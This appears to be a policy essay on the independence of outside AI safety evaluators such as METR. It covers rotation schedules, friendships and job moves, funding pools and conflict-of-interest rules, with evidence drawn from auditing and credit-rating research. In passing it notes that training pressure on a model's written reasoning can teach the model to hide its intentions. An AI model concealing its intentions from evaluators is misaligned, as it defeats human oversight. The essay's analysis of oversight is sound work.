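At Anthropic, for example, A leaves after year 1 and C joins B, which already knows the systems. B leaves after year 2 and A returns. The schedule starts again in year 4. The evaluator listed first in year 1 would serve only one year at the start, and would ideally already know the developer.

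The schedule has eight places to fill each year, so two evaluators work with three developers each and the third works with two. If each place takes six people four months, as Apollo's pilot at OpenAI did, an evaluator with three places would keep a team of six busy all year. The full schedule would need about 16 person-years annually. That seems feasible for an organisation of METR's size, though it would leave smaller ones with little time for their own research.

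Every evaluator would examine every developer within three years. Each would also know that a rival would soon see the same systems and could notice whatever it had missed or excused. Departing Chinese partners made more corrections in that situation. The risk of leaks would rise, because each evaluator would see the secrets of two or three competing companies in a single year. An evaluator could reduce this risk by using a separate team for each developer, but it would then need more people.

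The main weakness is that the break lasts only a year. An evaluator that knows it will soon return still has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer, and Chinese audit partners favoured old clients even after two years away. Three evaluators can't do much better if every developer is to have two of them, because each evaluator must then be with each developer two-thirds of the time. With a fourth, each could alternate two years with a developer and two years away, an even split like the five years on and five off in US audit partner rules. Each evaluator would also cover only two developers at a time. Training a fourth capable evaluator would therefore do more for independence than tightening the rules for the existing three.

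The schedule should allow exceptions when there is good reason. If a rotation were due on 1 January and a serious incident happened in December, it would be foolish to replace the evaluator that knew the systems best. But any change to the schedule should be public, along with the reason for it. In Gipper and colleagues' data, some audit partners left before their five years were up without an evident reason such as retirement or promotion. In the year before these unexplained departures, inspectors were about 14 percentage points more likely to find severe faults in the audit. At present, nobody outside can tell whether an evaluator that stops working with a developer has finished, quit or not been invited back. A published schedule would at least let outsiders see that an evaluator had left early and ask why.

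## Friendships, shared offices and job moves

A rotation schedule could take METR out of Anthropic for a year, but METR's staff would still have friends there. Contracts, free tokens and other ties between organisations usually leave a written record and can end on a known date, whereas friendships often leave no record and people keep them when they change jobs. If the new evaluator's team leader used to share a flat with the engineer whose monitoring system the team must test, changing evaluators has made the evaluation less independent.

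Personal ties are easier to deal with in one respect, because an evaluating organisation can often take the person concerned off the work. Removing one person doesn't help when the whole organisation depends on the developer.

### How an honest person becomes biased

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argued that auditors seldom consciously decide to betray investors. They described a gradual process of "moral seduction". People look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike than in evidence they like, so an auditor who wants to agree with a client tends to find reasons that seem honest. An auditor who has accepted one doubtful entry then finds it harder to object to a slightly worse one the next year. The threat of punishment does little to stop this, because the auditor doesn't think anything is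 wrong.

Bazerman, Moore and George Loewenstein described an experiment on such bias in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). All participants read the same information about a fictional company for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one of them. The sellers' auditors reported much higher values than the buyers' auditors.

To check whether the auditors were simply telling clients what they wanted to hear, the researchers asked the auditors for a private estimate of the company's true value, and offered them money for coming close to the view of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates that were 30% higher on average than those of the buyers' auditors.

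The researchers found something similar when 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounting than those who imagined working for an outside investor.

Nobody in these experiments had a reputation to lose or a colleague checking their work. Ronald King's *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game* (2002) tested whether colleagues make a difference. People playing auditors were too ready to trust managers' empty assurances, but the bias disappeared when they belonged to groups that pressured members to follow group norms. An evaluator with demanding colleagues may therefore be much less biased than the first experiments suggest, provided those colleagues aren't also friends of the developer.

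METR has itself warned that conversation can bias people's judgement. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, then privately followed up with five whose answers implied more risk. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) noted that employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey, though the reviewers had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five hard. METR's reviewers also talk to Anthropic's staff, and the two groups shared a channel on Anthropic's messaging system for this review.

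Some direct evidence on social ties comes from auditing. In *Do School Ties between Auditors and Client Executives Influence Audit Outcomes?* (2016), Yuyan Guan, Lixin Su, Donghui Wu and Zhifeng Yang studied Chinese auditors who had attended the same university as an executive at the client. These auditors were more likely to give a favourable opinion, especially when the client was in financial trouble. The clients were also more likely to have to correct their profits downwards later, which suggests the auditors had been too lenient rather than better informed. A shared university is a crude measure of friendship, and executives may have picked auditors they expected to be friendly. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that professional training makes social ties harmless.

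### Job moves in auditing, credit rating and law

Auditors often go to work for companies they have audited. In *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (2004), Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams studied companies that had a former partner of their current audit firm as an officer or director. These companies had larger unexplained accruals than others and were more likely to just meet analysts' profit forecasts.

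The remaining auditors may have been reluctant to challenge their old boss, or the former partner may have known what they would check. A more innocent explanation is that companies with complicated accounts have more reason to hire an experienced auditor. In *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (2005), Marshall Geiger, David North and Brendan O'Connell found no general sign of manipulated profits at companies that hired senior financial staff from their auditor. The evidence that a former colleague at the client corrupts an audit is therefore mixed.

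The prospect of a job can also affect people's judgement. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied credit rating analysts who left to work for companies they had rated, comparing each analyst's rating of the future employer with another agency's rating of the same company. The departing analysts became more generous to their future employers before they left, but not to the other companies they rated.

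This is strong evidence because it largely rules out two other explanations. If the future employers had become safer, the other agency should have raised its ratings too. If the departing analysts had been lenient by nature, they would have inflated everyone's ratings.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal, tracked the careers of 336 lawyers at the US financial regulator who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the regulator had generally enforced the law more aggressively than their colleagues, as measured by the damages collected relative to investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the case named the chief executive. The researchers found some evidence of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington,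 DC.

The two groups probably differed because they wanted to impress different employers. The credit analysts went to work for the companies they had rated, which benefited directly from a higher rating. The lawyers went to law firms, which were not the defendants and could charge clients more for someone who had won difficult cases.

An AI developer's safety team would probably like to hire an evaluator who is good at finding faults, but its executives might prefer a report that doesn't delay a release. Public reports can help by giving evaluators a reason to be critical, since a sharp published criticism shows their skill to other employers too. If the developer redacts the best evidence, outsiders can't see how good the work was, and the evaluator can impress only the developer with it.

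### Personal ties among AI evaluators

METR has disclosed working at a shared research centre, Constellation, in Berkeley, California. Constellation reports that over 200 people use the workspace each week, from dozens of AI safety organisations in nonprofits, universities, industry and government. Dozens of people have gone from its programmes to safety jobs at places such as METR, Redwood Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A researcher there might test a company's model and then have lunch with the people who trained it. King's finding about group pressure is less reassuring there, because the group whose respect an evaluator wants may include the developer's staff.

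Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. If so, his appointment was not a conflict during the investigation, and METR could prevent a later one by keeping the investigator off its future assessments of OpenAI.

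People also move between developers and evaluators. Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR. Bak-Coleman describes a former OpenAI employee who joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. Another person advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, contributed to its safety document for GPT-4o, and later helped write a Transluce report that tested GPT-4o. None of this shows that anyone went easy on a former employer. Some people leave a developer because they are unhappy with its safety work, so any bias they have could be against it.

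The most serious case is METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bak-Coleman noted from METR's own disclosures that one of the evaluators was in job talks with Anthropic. The standard checklist requires AI evaluators to disclose only whether their staff also work for the developer, so METR could correctly answer no. An auditor in this position would have to tell the audit firm, which would normally take them off the audit.

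It is hard to say whether the job talks affected the assessment. The team had criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report, and other people also worked on the conclusions. But the team was small, much of its evidence was ambiguous, and Cornaggia and her colleagues found bias in just this situation. Unlike with a friendship, METR could have avoided the problem by reassigning one person when the talks began.

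Personal contact sometimes comes before the official review. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a few METR staff had commented as individuals on early drafts of Anthropic's report before METR formally began reviewing it. An early version of METR's review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9. METR explained that Anthropic had revised its report to address many of them, which is a good result. The numbers would also have fallen if Anthropic had persuaded friendly reviewers to drop some fair criticisms.

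The same review contains evidence that METR's reviewers questioned what Anthropic told them. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. METR asked for details, and Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

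### Common donors and effective altruism

Many people in this field also share donors and beliefs. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good, and many of its supporters see advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Philanthropists connected with the movement have funded much of the research on AI safety.

Gyges traces one set of connections between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI. Its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and used to employ several prominent METR staff members. METR seems to have mostly ended its funding tie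 to Coefficient Giving, but its recent income includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

METR can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't mention investors. METR's supporters include donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Much of the money that fund distributes comes from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

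Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the pattern extends well beyond METR. The post looks at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move among all three. One METR board member, for example, was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if investors in BP and Shell funded a charity that paid for supposedly independent inspections of oil companies.

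The comparison is effective as an argument about independence in appearance. Under METR's own conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Many reasonable people would trust it less, at least before reading it.

It is less convincing on independence in fact. An oil investor who pays for inspections presumably wants the company to pass. These donors stand to gain if Anthropic prospers, but they also pay for safety research because they think companies like Anthropic may be building something very dangerous. An evaluator trying to please them could have reason to exaggerate the risk as well as play it down. But Bak-Coleman's point is about the structure and doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

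Critics often conflate two complaints about effective altruism. One is that evaluators are too close to AI companies, especially Anthropic, to criticise them, which would tend to make METR's reports too mild. The other is that evaluators and some of the companies share an exaggerated fear of AI, which would tend to make the reports too alarming. Both complaints could be right about different findings, because an evaluator could trust a company's safeguards too much and also be too quick to believe that AI is accelerating dangerously.

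In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn about capture by both industry and ideology. They propose that lawmakers decide which risks need outside checks, so that evaluators only apply criteria someone else has set. This would limit how much evaluators' beliefs influence what they look for, but evaluators would still have to interpret ambiguous evidence.

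Beliefs also differ from job offers because people can't recuse themselves from what they believe. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016), Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued that treating every personal view in medical research as a conflict of interest makes the term so broad that it distracts from financial conflicts. It would be foolish to bar everyone who thinks AI is dangerous from testing whether it is. It would be better to include some capable people who think the danger is overstated and let them publish their disagreements.

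### What the evaluators' defenders say

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. The field's small size explains why these ties exist, but doesn't make them less likely to bias anyone. It also means that a rule against evaluators knowing people at the company could exclude most of those able to do the work.

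An evaluator could plausibly benefit from hiring a developer's former staff. A former OpenAI engineer, for example, may know which logs the company keeps and which alerts its staff tend to ignore. But this knowledge is most useful for evaluating OpenAI, where the engineer's old friendships are strongest. The evaluator could use the knowledge without letting the engineer decide how serious a problem is.

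Another defence is that METR revealed most of these ties itself, including its staff's friendships and the job talks, which nobody forced it to mention. METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Gyges, its harshest critic on this issue, praises its candour.

However, disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). In their experiment, advisers looked closely at jars of coins and then advised estimators, who had seen the jars only briefly, on how much money each held. When the researchers paid advisers for the estimators' accuracy, the advice averaged about $16. It averaged about $20 when they paid advisers for high estimates, and about $24 when they also told the estimators about this payment. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate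 once the estimators had been warned, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough.

The experiment involved strangers paid to inflate a guess, so the effect may be much weaker among METR's evaluators. But it is still a good reason to remove a conflict, when that is easy, rather than just disclose it. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. That would be cheap, and METR would no longer have to judge for itself how its friendships look to outsiders.

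### How long a cooling-off period should last

US law makes auditors wait before taking certain jobs with their clients. Under section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm may not audit a public company if the company's chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accountant worked on its audit for that firm in the year before the new audit began. The Securities and Exchange Commission extended the rule to most members of the audit team who take any job overseeing the company's financial reports.

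The penalty falls on the audit firm, which loses the client. This works because the client usually wants to keep its auditor and so delays the appointment. The same rule could backfire in AI, because a developer could get rid of an evaluator it disliked by hiring the head of the evaluation team. It would be better to put the duty on the developer and the person it hires, and let the evaluation organisation continue its work.

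A long ban would also do more damage here than in accounting. A former auditor has thousands of possible employers, but only a few companies build frontier models. A three-year ban would stop an evaluator who had assessed two of them from joining either, which might persuade talented people to join a developer straight after university and never work as evaluators.

One year seems about the longest wait the field could accept before people who lead an evaluation or write its conclusions join the developer they assessed. A year gives the evaluator time to replace any secret tests the departing person knew, and at the recent pace of releases, the developer will probably have several new models by then. The wait also makes a future job a less immediate reward for a favorable report. If two of METR's roughly 25 technical staff left each year for a developer they had assessed, paying each of them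 $250,000 for the year of waiting would cost METR $500,000 a year, which it could easily afford after its recent fundraising. The departing staff could spend that year testing other companies' models.

An evaluator should step aside as soon as either side seriously raises the possibility of a job. This matters more than the waiting period, because the credit analysts inflated their ratings before they left. Losing an evaluator could hurt a team of two or three people, but finding a substitute is easier than persuading readers to ignore the conflict.

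People who move from a developer to an evaluator could wait longer before evaluating their former employer, because they can work on other companies' models in the meantime. Under US rules, former employees of a client can't take part in auditing any period when they worked there. That rule would be hard to apply to AI models, which are built on earlier ones, so a fixed wait of two years would be simpler. If six of METR's 25 technical staff had recently come from three developers, two from each, METR would still have 23 people free to evaluate any one of them. Former employees who still hold shares in the developer would have to sell them before evaluating it. Disclosure could cover a longer period, such as the 48 months that the journal *PNAS* requires, according to Bak-Coleman.

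A waiting period doesn't remove the conflict of interest that a friendship creates. Spouses, partners and housemates of people at a developer should not take part in evaluating it. Ordinary friendships are too common to exclude everyone who has one, so evaluators could report them without names, for instance by stating that two of six team members have close friends in the group under review. Someone without such ties should have the final say on the conclusions.

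These limits could become stricter as the field grows. Kalkar and colleagues note that Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. This demand should lead more people to train as evaluators.

US law also requires credit rating agencies to review the work of analysts who go to work for a company they helped rate in the previous year. The agency must check whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating, and revise it if necessary. AI evaluators could adopt this rule without shrinking their pool of staff. For example, if the job talks during the November assessment lead to someone joining Anthropic, METR could ask people who had no part in the assessment to re-examine that person's contribution against the unredacted evidence, and publish whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

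## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Even if METR took everyone with a friend at Anthropic off its next assessment, Anthropic would still have chosen METR. A developer often chooses its evaluator, pays it and can dismiss it. Choosing the evaluator lets the developer look for a lenient one, paying it lets the developer reward a mild report, and being able to dismiss it lets the developer punish a harsh one.

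The power to choose an evaluator and the power to pay it don't have to go together. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay, as Kalkar and colleagues point out. METR, by contrast, takes no fee from Anthropic, but Anthropic chose it and, as Gyges complains, can revoke whatever authority it has. If most bias comes from these powers, taking them away from developers should let evaluators collaborate closely and still report honestly.

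### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best test of this idea comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of its most polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat.

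Plants chose and paid their own auditors, and many of the reports were made up, even though the existing rules looked strict. The regulator certified auditors, reviewed their certificates every two years and could strike off anyone who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

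The researchers sent other testers to the same plants to check the auditors' readings. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the researchers' testers found that 59% did. Auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

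The researchers put about half the plants, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this kind, repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
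- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it.

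Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when pollution exceeded ten times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour where plants expected someone to act on them. An honest AI evaluation would likewise achieve little if nobody would delay a release because of it.

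### Which parts deserve the credit

The experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or re-checks mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all three. The three changes also depend on one another. An auditor with a generous fee and no re-checks could collect it without taking any measurements. An auditor that faces re-checks but needs the plant to hire it again still gains from a reputation for leniency.

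The accuracy bonus started a year later, so there is separate evidence for its effect. Reported pollution had been falling at plants in the new system, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, but no randomly chosen group went without it, so another change at the same time could have contributed. The evidence for re-checks is weaker. Audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old system after testers had re-checked one of their clients there.

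Higher pay alone probably didn't make auditors much stricter. Audit firms that earned more at their assigned plants had more money to spend on all their audits, but they were still lenient at the plants that hired them.

Duflo and colleagues saw their experiment partly as a test of Bazerman and colleagues' view that close involvement with a client biases auditors. But the auditors in Gujarat spent only about three days a year at each plant. The experiment is strong evidence that outsiders stop skewing reports for money when the client no longer controls their selection and pay. It provides little evidence about whether people who work inside a company for months will stay impartial, because they have more time to form friendships and adopt shared assumptions.

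AI evaluations are also harder to re-check than factory tests. A tester can return to a factory ten days later with the same instruments, but two competent teams could study the same Anthropic records and honestly disagree about how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

### When bond issuers began to pay

A change in the bond market gives better evidence about the effect of payment alone. Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors originally paid for these ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012).

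When investors paid for S&P's ratings, S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. Stronger company finances can't explain the rise, since they should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too. S&P became more generous only on bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or had weaker credit quality, where it had more reason to please the issuer.

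A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. S&P may have been too strict before 1974, or issuers may have told it more once they were customers. But it is hard to see why either would affect only the bonds with the greatest conflicts of interest. Günter Strobl and Han Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, later compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found a similar pattern. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

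Paying the rating agencies also gave issuers some power to choose between them. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top rating for its mortgage securities from one agency could go to another. Government approval of the agencies did not prevent this.

### How AI evaluators get their money

AI evaluators have several sources of money, but in most cases the developer keeps at least one of the three powers.

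| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Fees and access |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors, with free tokens from developers | Tokens and access |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, if the developer agrees | The British government | Access |
| Licensed verifier, without a pool | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Fees, and access unless the law requires it |
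| Compulsory pool with guaranteed access | The fund | Developers, through fixed fees | Goodwill |

Anthropic pays Accenture and so keeps all three powers. In October 2026, Anthropic named METR, Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, as its evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Using several groups with different sources of funding is sensible because they are less likely to share a bias. But Anthropic selected all of them, and its rules on evaluators' finances wouldn't stop it from leaving out a group it expected to be hostile.

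METR lists a wide range of donors, including the Pew and Packard foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Anthropic can't cut off any of this money, so METR is much less exposed to financial pressure from the company than an evaluator that depends on its fees.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count a grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but count a developer's credits, such as free tokens, as only partly under its control. They studied twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, money and model access they needed never had more than partial independence.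 This follows partly from how they define independence, which includes being able to continue without a provider's approval. Still, it describes METR's position fairly well. METR has far more money than those projects, but it can't continue testing an unreleased model if the developer objects.

Government evaluators have the same weakness. British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so a developer can't cut its budget, but no law makes developers hand over unreleased models, so the institute depends on voluntary access. A developer that dislikes its work could offer less access next time without formally dismissing anyone. A public body that lacks access may also end up with a minor role. Adan and colleagues found that in three joint exercises by the international network of government AI institutes, those leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling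 data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model.

### What a licence can and can't do

US lawmakers are increasingly interested in independent verification organisations, expert groups that the government licenses to judge whether an AI system meets set criteria. A California law enacted in September 2026 lets organisations apply for this status by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but doesn't require developers to use them. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce.

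Licensing should keep out incompetent evaluators, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient of the competent ones. Gujarat's auditors were licensed too. Connecticut's law could make the problem worse, because a company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. That encourages companies to seek verification, but also to choose a verifier who will pass them.

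The Illinois law that mandates annual audits from 2028 may go further, because it requires auditors to be "financially independent" of frontier developers. If an audit firm can't meet that test while the developer pays its bill, the money has to reach the auditor some other way, and a pool is the obvious choice.

### A pool for AI

Stanciuc reported that Anthropic has said pooled or government money would be better. Kalkar and colleagues offer a detailed plan for a pool. A public or nonprofit oversight body would decide which evaluators qualify and review their work. A separately governed fund would collect fees from developers, assign evaluators and pay them. Neither developers nor evaluators would have a say in running the fund.

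A pool for the four main frontier developers would cost about $12 million a year, an average of $3 million per developer. A rotation schedule with two evaluator teams at each developer, or eight in all, would take about 16 person-years annually. At $500,000 per person-year, including computing and overheads, that comes to $8 million. Another $2 million could pay for re-checks, $1 million for investigating incidents, and $1 million for training new evaluators and running the fund. Money isn't the obstacle, since Anthropic's planned investment in its partnership with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year.

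The law should require developers to pay in advance, so that none can cut its contribution after a bad report. Kalkar and colleagues would base fees on the expected work, so a developer that releases five major models would pay more than a developer that releases one. A voluntary pool would be weaker even if developers couldn't take their money back. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

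The fund could draw evaluators at random from those with the right skills and no serious conflicts of interest. A developer could object to an evaluator by documenting a conflict or a lack of expertise, and the fund would decide. The fund would need to judge these objections strictly while evaluators are scarce. If only two eligible groups could test OpenAI's models for scheming, OpenAI could choose one by rejecting the other without giving a reason.

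Assignments should last longer than a single test. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year when an auditor needs time to learn about the client, as an evaluator of an AI developer does. With a two-year term that only the fund could end, evaluators could get to know a developer's systems and staff without worrying that they would lose the job over a harsh report.

Each year, the fund could re-check two of its eight evaluations in full, or a fifth of the test results from all eight. Suppose one evaluator has misreported five results out of 100. Re-running a random 20 of those 100 results has a 68% chance of catching at least one misreported result. Choosing two whole evaluations at random has only a 25% chance of including that evaluator's work, so spreading the re-checks across all eight is the better deterrent.

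Re-running tests can expose false results, but it can't show whether an evaluator interpreted true results too generously. To catch that, the fund could sometimes have a second team separately judge the same evidence, including anything the developer wants kept from the public. The UK AI Security Institute would suit this role because it has its own budget and wouldn't need to compete for the fund's assignments, much as Gujarat's engineering colleges didn't compete with the auditors they checked.

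The accuracy bonus would be hard to copy. The fund could pay more for test results that others can reproduce, but on questions of judgement, a bonus for agreeing with the re-checkers would encourage evaluators to guess what the re-checkers will say. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, not for favourable results or for the number of failures they find. They also propose that the fund consider the quality of past work when it assigns evaluators, which is a more practical way to reward accuracy.

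### If a developer can still refuse

Having a fund assign evaluators doesn't work if developers can refuse the one they are assigned. Suppose the fund sends METR to Google, and Google says it can't accommodate METR's staff. If the fund then offers Apollo Research, Google has regained some of its power to choose, and it can keep refusing until it gets the evaluator it wants. If the fund sends nobody, Google has paid its fee but avoided an evaluation.

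A refusal therefore has to have consequences for the developer. The fund could publish the refusal and decline to send a substitute, and the law could bar the developer from releasing the model until the evaluation takes place. Even severe penalties may not be enough if nobody enforces them. In Gujarat, a plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, yet around 30% of plants in the experiment filed none in a given year. Some said the rules didn't apply to them. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that, under the old system, some of the plants that didn't file were especially dirty.

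Developers are more likely to refuse particular requests than to refuse an evaluation altogether. A company could agree to an evaluation but withhold logs the evaluators need. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending such disputes to an arbitrator with the final say. The developer could suggest other evidence but couldn't insist on it. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer couldn't pass by withholding information.

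Changing who pays the evaluator wouldn't end redactions. METR charged nothing for its November assessment, and Anthropic still redacted most of the key evidence. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, an oversight body would receive the full report. The public would still have to trust someone, but not necessarily an evaluator chosen by the developer.

Re-checkers would also need guaranteed, standing access, with the right to look at records from before they arrived. Gujarat's plants knew when auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day, but unannounced re-checks made this less useful. An AI developer will always know that re-checkers are coming if it has to set up their accounts first.

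### Slower, less expert or more political

One objection to taking these powers from developers is that a public body might use them badly. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine settings, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and medical software. They describe public bodies as more independent than auditors chosen by the company, but less flexible. Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where the risks are severe, the information is sensitive and a few companies dominate the market.

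One proposal is for governments to take a direct part in the most safety-critical AI evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private evaluators could handle black-box tests and reviews of company governance and security, under public supervision. In the US or the EU, the public body responsible might need hundreds of employees. That is many times the size of METR's technical staff, so a government would struggle to find enough people with the right skills, particularly on public salaries.

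Stein and colleagues describe how other industries divide the work, but they don't measure whether that division improves audits. They caution that their estimate of staff numbers is rough. The comparison is a good reason to expect governments to become involved in AI evaluation, but it is weaker evidence that governments would do it well.

A pool avoids much of the staffing problem because the public body doesn't have to do most of the testing. The body could assign METR, Apollo or a commercial firm, and would need only enough experts of its own to recognise poor work. The process could still be slow. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release models about two months apart, and awarding a government contract can easily take longer. Two-year terms would help, because evaluators would already be in place when a new model is ready.

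Political pressure is harder to avoid. A government might prefer gentle evaluators if it wants its companies to win a race with China, or harsh ones if it has quarrelled with a company. A government's priorities can also change quickly. In June 2025, a few months after a new administration took office, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Moving the fund outside government helps only up to a point. One of Kalkar and colleagues' models is the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, a nonprofit funded by compulsory fees. But the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its board members. The commission removed the board's chair in 2021, and the next one resigned at its request in 2025, each within months of a new president taking office. An AI fund would be safer if its leaders served fixed, staggered terms and nobody could remove them without proving misconduct.

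Even then, the fund would choose, pay and dismiss evaluators, the same powers that let developers threaten their independence. An evaluator that relied on the fund for all its income might avoid findings that embarrassed the fund or the government behind it. That is a good reason to keep donor-funded evaluators outside the pool. They could test released models without anyone's permission and freely report anything the fund's evaluators missed.

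## Conflict-of-interest rules that AI evaluators follow now

No pooled fund for AI evaluations exists yet, so developers still choose their evaluators. Readers' main protection against a biased report is the rules that the evaluators wrote themselves. These rules are fairly strict about money but much vaguer about job offers, relatives and the hope of being invited back.

### The evaluators' own standard

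The AI Evaluator Forum published its standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists AEF-1 among the standards to which METR staff contributed. It made sense for evaluators to write the standard because they probably know better than anyone which terms a developer will accept, but they also had an interest in writing one they could meet.

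Three of its clauses address conflicts of interest. Section 2.2 requires that the developer has not exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Section 2.4 requires them to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and a checklist has specific questions about these, such as whether anyone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

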